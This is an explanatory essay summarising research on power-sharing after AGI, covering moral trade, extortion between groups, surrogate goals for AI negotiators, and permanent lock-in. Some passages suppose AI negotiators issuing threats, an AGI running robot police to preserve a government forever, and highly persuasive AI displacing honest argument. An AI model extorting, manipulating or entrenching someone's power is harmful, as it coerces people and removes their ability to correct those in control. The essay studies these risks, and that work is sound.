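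Without an agreement, everyone chooses copies and gets 1,000 units of value. If they all agree to create civilisations instead, each person gets one unit from each of a million galaxies, for a total of a million units, which makes everyone 1,000 times better off by their own standards.

Each person would do even better by keeping their own galaxy for copies while everyone else created civilisations. Spreading power therefore achieves nothing here unless people can make each other contribute. In another of Forethought's examples, 10 billion people have $100 trillion between them. They spend $99 trillion on the shared good if they coordinate and nothing if they don't. A dictator with the same tastes and all the money would also spend nothing on it. Forethought doubts that voluntary contracts would solve the problem and favours an elected government that can tax people to pay for shared moral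 aims.

The result depends on what people want. Suppose there are 100 units of wealth, and nobody wants more than one unit for private use. A dictator would take one and spend 99 on shared aims. If 50 people divided the wealth equally and cared little enough about the shared aims, each would keep one unit for private use, leaving 50 for shared aims. Forethought also notes that people today seem to spend a fairly fixed fraction of their money on good causes, even when they could do far more good per dollar. If that continues, coordination won't increase the fraction.

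People could also agree on something bad or worthless. Forethought's examples are excessive punishment for wrongdoers and leaving huge regions of space empty as nature reserves.

### Rival claims, threats and bans

Trade works badly when groups want the same resources for different purposes. If two groups both want every galaxy, each can gain only what the other loses, unless they find a use that satisfies both. For example, if one group values happiness and the other values wisdom, they might create beings who are both very happy and very wise. But even a perfect combination could at most double what each of two equal groups gets, and nobody is likely to find one that suits 100 groups. Similar views can be the hardest to reconcile. Two people who want to fill the universe with worship of different gods have less to trade with each other than either has with an environmentalist.

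This problem could get worse as people get richer. Once they have all the food, housing and comfort they want, they may turn to wishes that have no limit, such as owning more galaxies than a rival. MacAskill's summary of the essay lists this as one of three main obstacles to reaching a good future through trade, along with threats and with barriers such as concentrated power.

Suppose Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't. Alice can extort some of Bob's resources by threatening to mistreat huge numbers of animals. *Factors of extortion scenarios* points out that this has the same structure as ordinary bargaining, because both sides prefer a payment to the threatened harm. But unlike in ordinary trade, Bob would be better off if Alice didn't exist.

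Carrying out even a few threats could make the future worse than an empty universe. Suppose 1 percent of resources went to carrying out threats, and those resources did 100 times as much harm as the same amount could do good. The other 99 percent would produce 99 units of good against 100 units of harm, for a total of −1. Even if everyone gave in to threats and none were carried out, people whose morals kept them from making threats could lose most of their resources to people who made them.

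Moorhouse and MacAskill work out how likely a mostly great future is for different kinds of moral view, assuming that some people hold the right view and can trade.

| What the right moral view is like | If people carry out some threats | If someone prevents threats |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A limited amount of good is enough, and goods can readily make up for harms | Likely | Likely |
| A limited amount of good is enough, but harms count much more than goods | Unlikely | Likely |
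| More good is always better | Uncertain or unlikely | Unlikely, unless other groups can share the same resources |

Researchers have proposed ways to make threats less harmful. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026) describes giving an AI negotiator an extra goal that it cares about as much as its original one. Bob's negotiator could, for instance, care as much about keeping a worthless digital token as about protecting animals. If Alice then threatened the token instead of animals and bargaining failed, she would destroy the token and no animal would suffer. For this to work, Alice has to believe that the negotiator cares about the token. She also has no reason to prefer threatening it unless the negotiator is slightly less likely to give in when she threatens animals. Even then, Bob can lose resources to her.

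*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) explores a related idea, in which AI negotiators that can examine each other's workings limit the damage when they fail to agree. Both proposals would make failed bargaining less harmful, but a law against extortion would protect Bob better if someone could enforce it.

Agreements between people with different moral views need enforcement, because a majority could promise utilitarians every distant galaxy and take them back later. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect superintelligence to make contracts that nobody can break and to find worthwhile trades with very little effort. But a majority could still forbid the trades. MacAskill points out that most rich countries ban MDMA and psychedelic drugs, which someone who values only pleasure might consider some of the best things money can buy. To be protected, people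 with minority views therefore need their own resources and some freedom to use them, as well as equal votes.

### Decisions that last forever

The technology that could enforce a fair bargain could also make a bad one permanent. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill describes how a world government might preserve a constitution forever. It would train an AGI to uphold the constitution, put the AGI in charge of robot police and soldiers, and store copies of it in many places. If later versions began to interpret the rules differently, the government could reload the original and compare its interpretation with theirs.

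MacAskill imagines Stalin making digital copies of himself to survive his body's death, and giving those copies every important job. A government might also design new people or digital minds to agree with it, so it would never need to suppress them.

A government wouldn't need all these powers at the start. If it could hold power for ten years, it might use that time to secure another 20, then another 40, and so on. Ten such periods would total more than 10,000 years. But if each had a 90 percent chance of success, the chance of completing all ten would be only 35 percent. The government would have to become more secure each time, which is plausible if technological surprises stop.

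Decisions can also become permanent without a world government. If star systems are easy to defend, whoever claims them first may keep them forever. Letting groups keep what they claim first would favour the most powerful groups of the time, and an auction would favour the richest. A fair division would preserve many moral views, some of which an unfair division could permanently exclude.

The critic of the essays accepts that some decisions could last, but thinks MacAskill doesn't show that their effects on the value of the future are predictable. For example, immortal people might become set in their ways, or might learn from their mistakes. This is a good objection about immortality but a less convincing one about dictatorship, because people who fight their way to absolute power are more likely than average to be cruel, and nobody would be left to oppose them or trade with them.

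Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) argues that following the usual advice to delay permanent decisions until people know more would make some good deals impossible. Suppose two countries have equal chances of winning a race for all the world's future resources, and each would be 90 percent as satisfied with half as with everything. If winning everything is worth 100 to each country and losing is worth 0, an agreement to share is worth 90 to each, while the race is worth only 50 on average. Once one country has won, it has no selfish reason to share. Tomasik's *Gains from Trade through Compromise* (2013) made an early case for preferring such compromises to a winner-takes-all fight.

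Early deals are dangerous because people may sign away the future before they understand what they are giving up. *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* therefore proposes limiting the fraction of future resources that anyone can stake and requiring people to show that they understand the terms. The limit would also protect later generations, who would otherwise inherit whatever was left.

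### Harmful values and competition that nobody chose

Spreading power also gives some of it to cruel people. Suppose 1 percent of people would use their resources to make others suffer. A ruler picked at random would have a 1 percent chance of being one of them, while equal shares for everyone would certainly give them 1 percent of resources. The average amount of cruelty is the same, but a majority could forbid it under shared power, which nobody could do under a cruel ruler. It is hard to give the majority enough power to stop torture without letting it ban everything it finds strange.

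The critic also objects that the model behind the essays leaves out futures that are worse than nothing, such as one in which people spread suffering wild animals across the universe. Moorhouse replies in the *Better Futures Discussion Thread* that he and MacAskill left out such futures to keep the argument focused, and that they don't consider them very unlikely. The omission matters a lot for deciding how to share power, because someone who mainly wants to prevent terrible suffering may care more about stopping the worst groups than about preserving the best ones.

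Some values could also win just because they spread better. In *Video and transcript of talk on "Can goodness compete?"*, from July 2025, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith imagines "locusts", beings that want only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. They might burn an entire galaxy to reach the next one 1 percent faster. Anyone who wanted to use the galaxy for something else would fall behind. Two countries in an arms race can agree to stop because both would prefer to spend the money on other things, but locusts lack that reason to stop because they want nothing besides growth and consumption.

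Carlsmith thinks the best futures probably require limits on such values, although the power to impose those limits could become tyrannical. He is unsure how bad a world of locusts would be, since the locusts would have to be intelligent and might be conscious. Millidge, in *Transcript of Beren Millidge's Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop* (2025), is more optimistic about competition because it produced human values. But humans evolved in small groups whose members needed one another, and competition between digital minds might not reward kindness in the same way.

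Competition can shape the future even if nobody has values like the locusts'. Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* gives the example of farming. Early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than hunter-gatherers, but farming fed more people on the same land, so farmers usually won fights over territory. Farming spread across the world even though most people would probably not have chosen it.

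When many moral views share power, the views that survive may be the ones that spread fastest, whatever their merits. Assadi describes three things that could prevent this: a world government, strong cooperation between independent powers, or defences so good that each group can ignore its rivals. If each has a 50 percent chance of being absent when the ones before it are absent, the chance of having none of them is 12.5 percent. Sharing power is much safer if at least one of them exists.

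One commenter on *How to make the future better*, a post about the essays, doubts that spreading power would preserve moral debate, because extremely persuasive AI systems might replace honest argument and competition would give every group a reason to use them. The commenter adds that a dictator could still benefit from "acausal" trade, which means acting as one hopes similar decision-makers in unreachable parts of the universe will act. The worry about persuasion is serious and also applies to elections and markets. Acausal trade is a much weaker reason to accept a dictator, since it would help only if the dictator accepted and acted on a disputed theory of rational choice.

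MacAskill's best guess is that, if humanity survives, the future will achieve 5 to 10 percent of its potential value on average, leaving aside the risk of extreme suffering. His earlier estimate was below 1 percent, and he raised it partly because of the possibility of trade. A reader in the discussion thread replies that if people will probably miss the best future, they should focus on making society better at improving itself. That would also favour spreading power, but mainly because people could correct each other's mistakes.

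### Testing convergence and trade

Researchers could already test on a small scale whether people's moral views converge. They could recruit people from very different moral traditions, randomly assign each person an AI adviser from one of several developers, and have them discuss hard moral questions with it for several months. If people reached similar conclusions whatever their tradition or adviser, and gave their own money accordingly, it would matter less who controlled advanced AI. If they stayed far apart, or if their conclusions depended on their adviser, a single ruler or a single AI adviser for everyone would be much more dangerous.

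A trial of moral trade could use AI to find and enforce deals between people with different values. For example, a meat eater might give up chicken if a vegetarian donated to the meat eater's favourite charity. Such deals are rare today, perhaps because they are hard to arrange. If people still refused them when AI made them easy, the gains in the galaxy example would probably never happen, and minority views would need legal protection more than bargaining power. The trial should also let some AI negotiators make threats, with only small sums at stake. If extortion stayed common despite surrogate goals and penalties, people who care most about preventing suffering would have good reason to want a common authority over the many holders of power, even if it sometimes blocked good trades.
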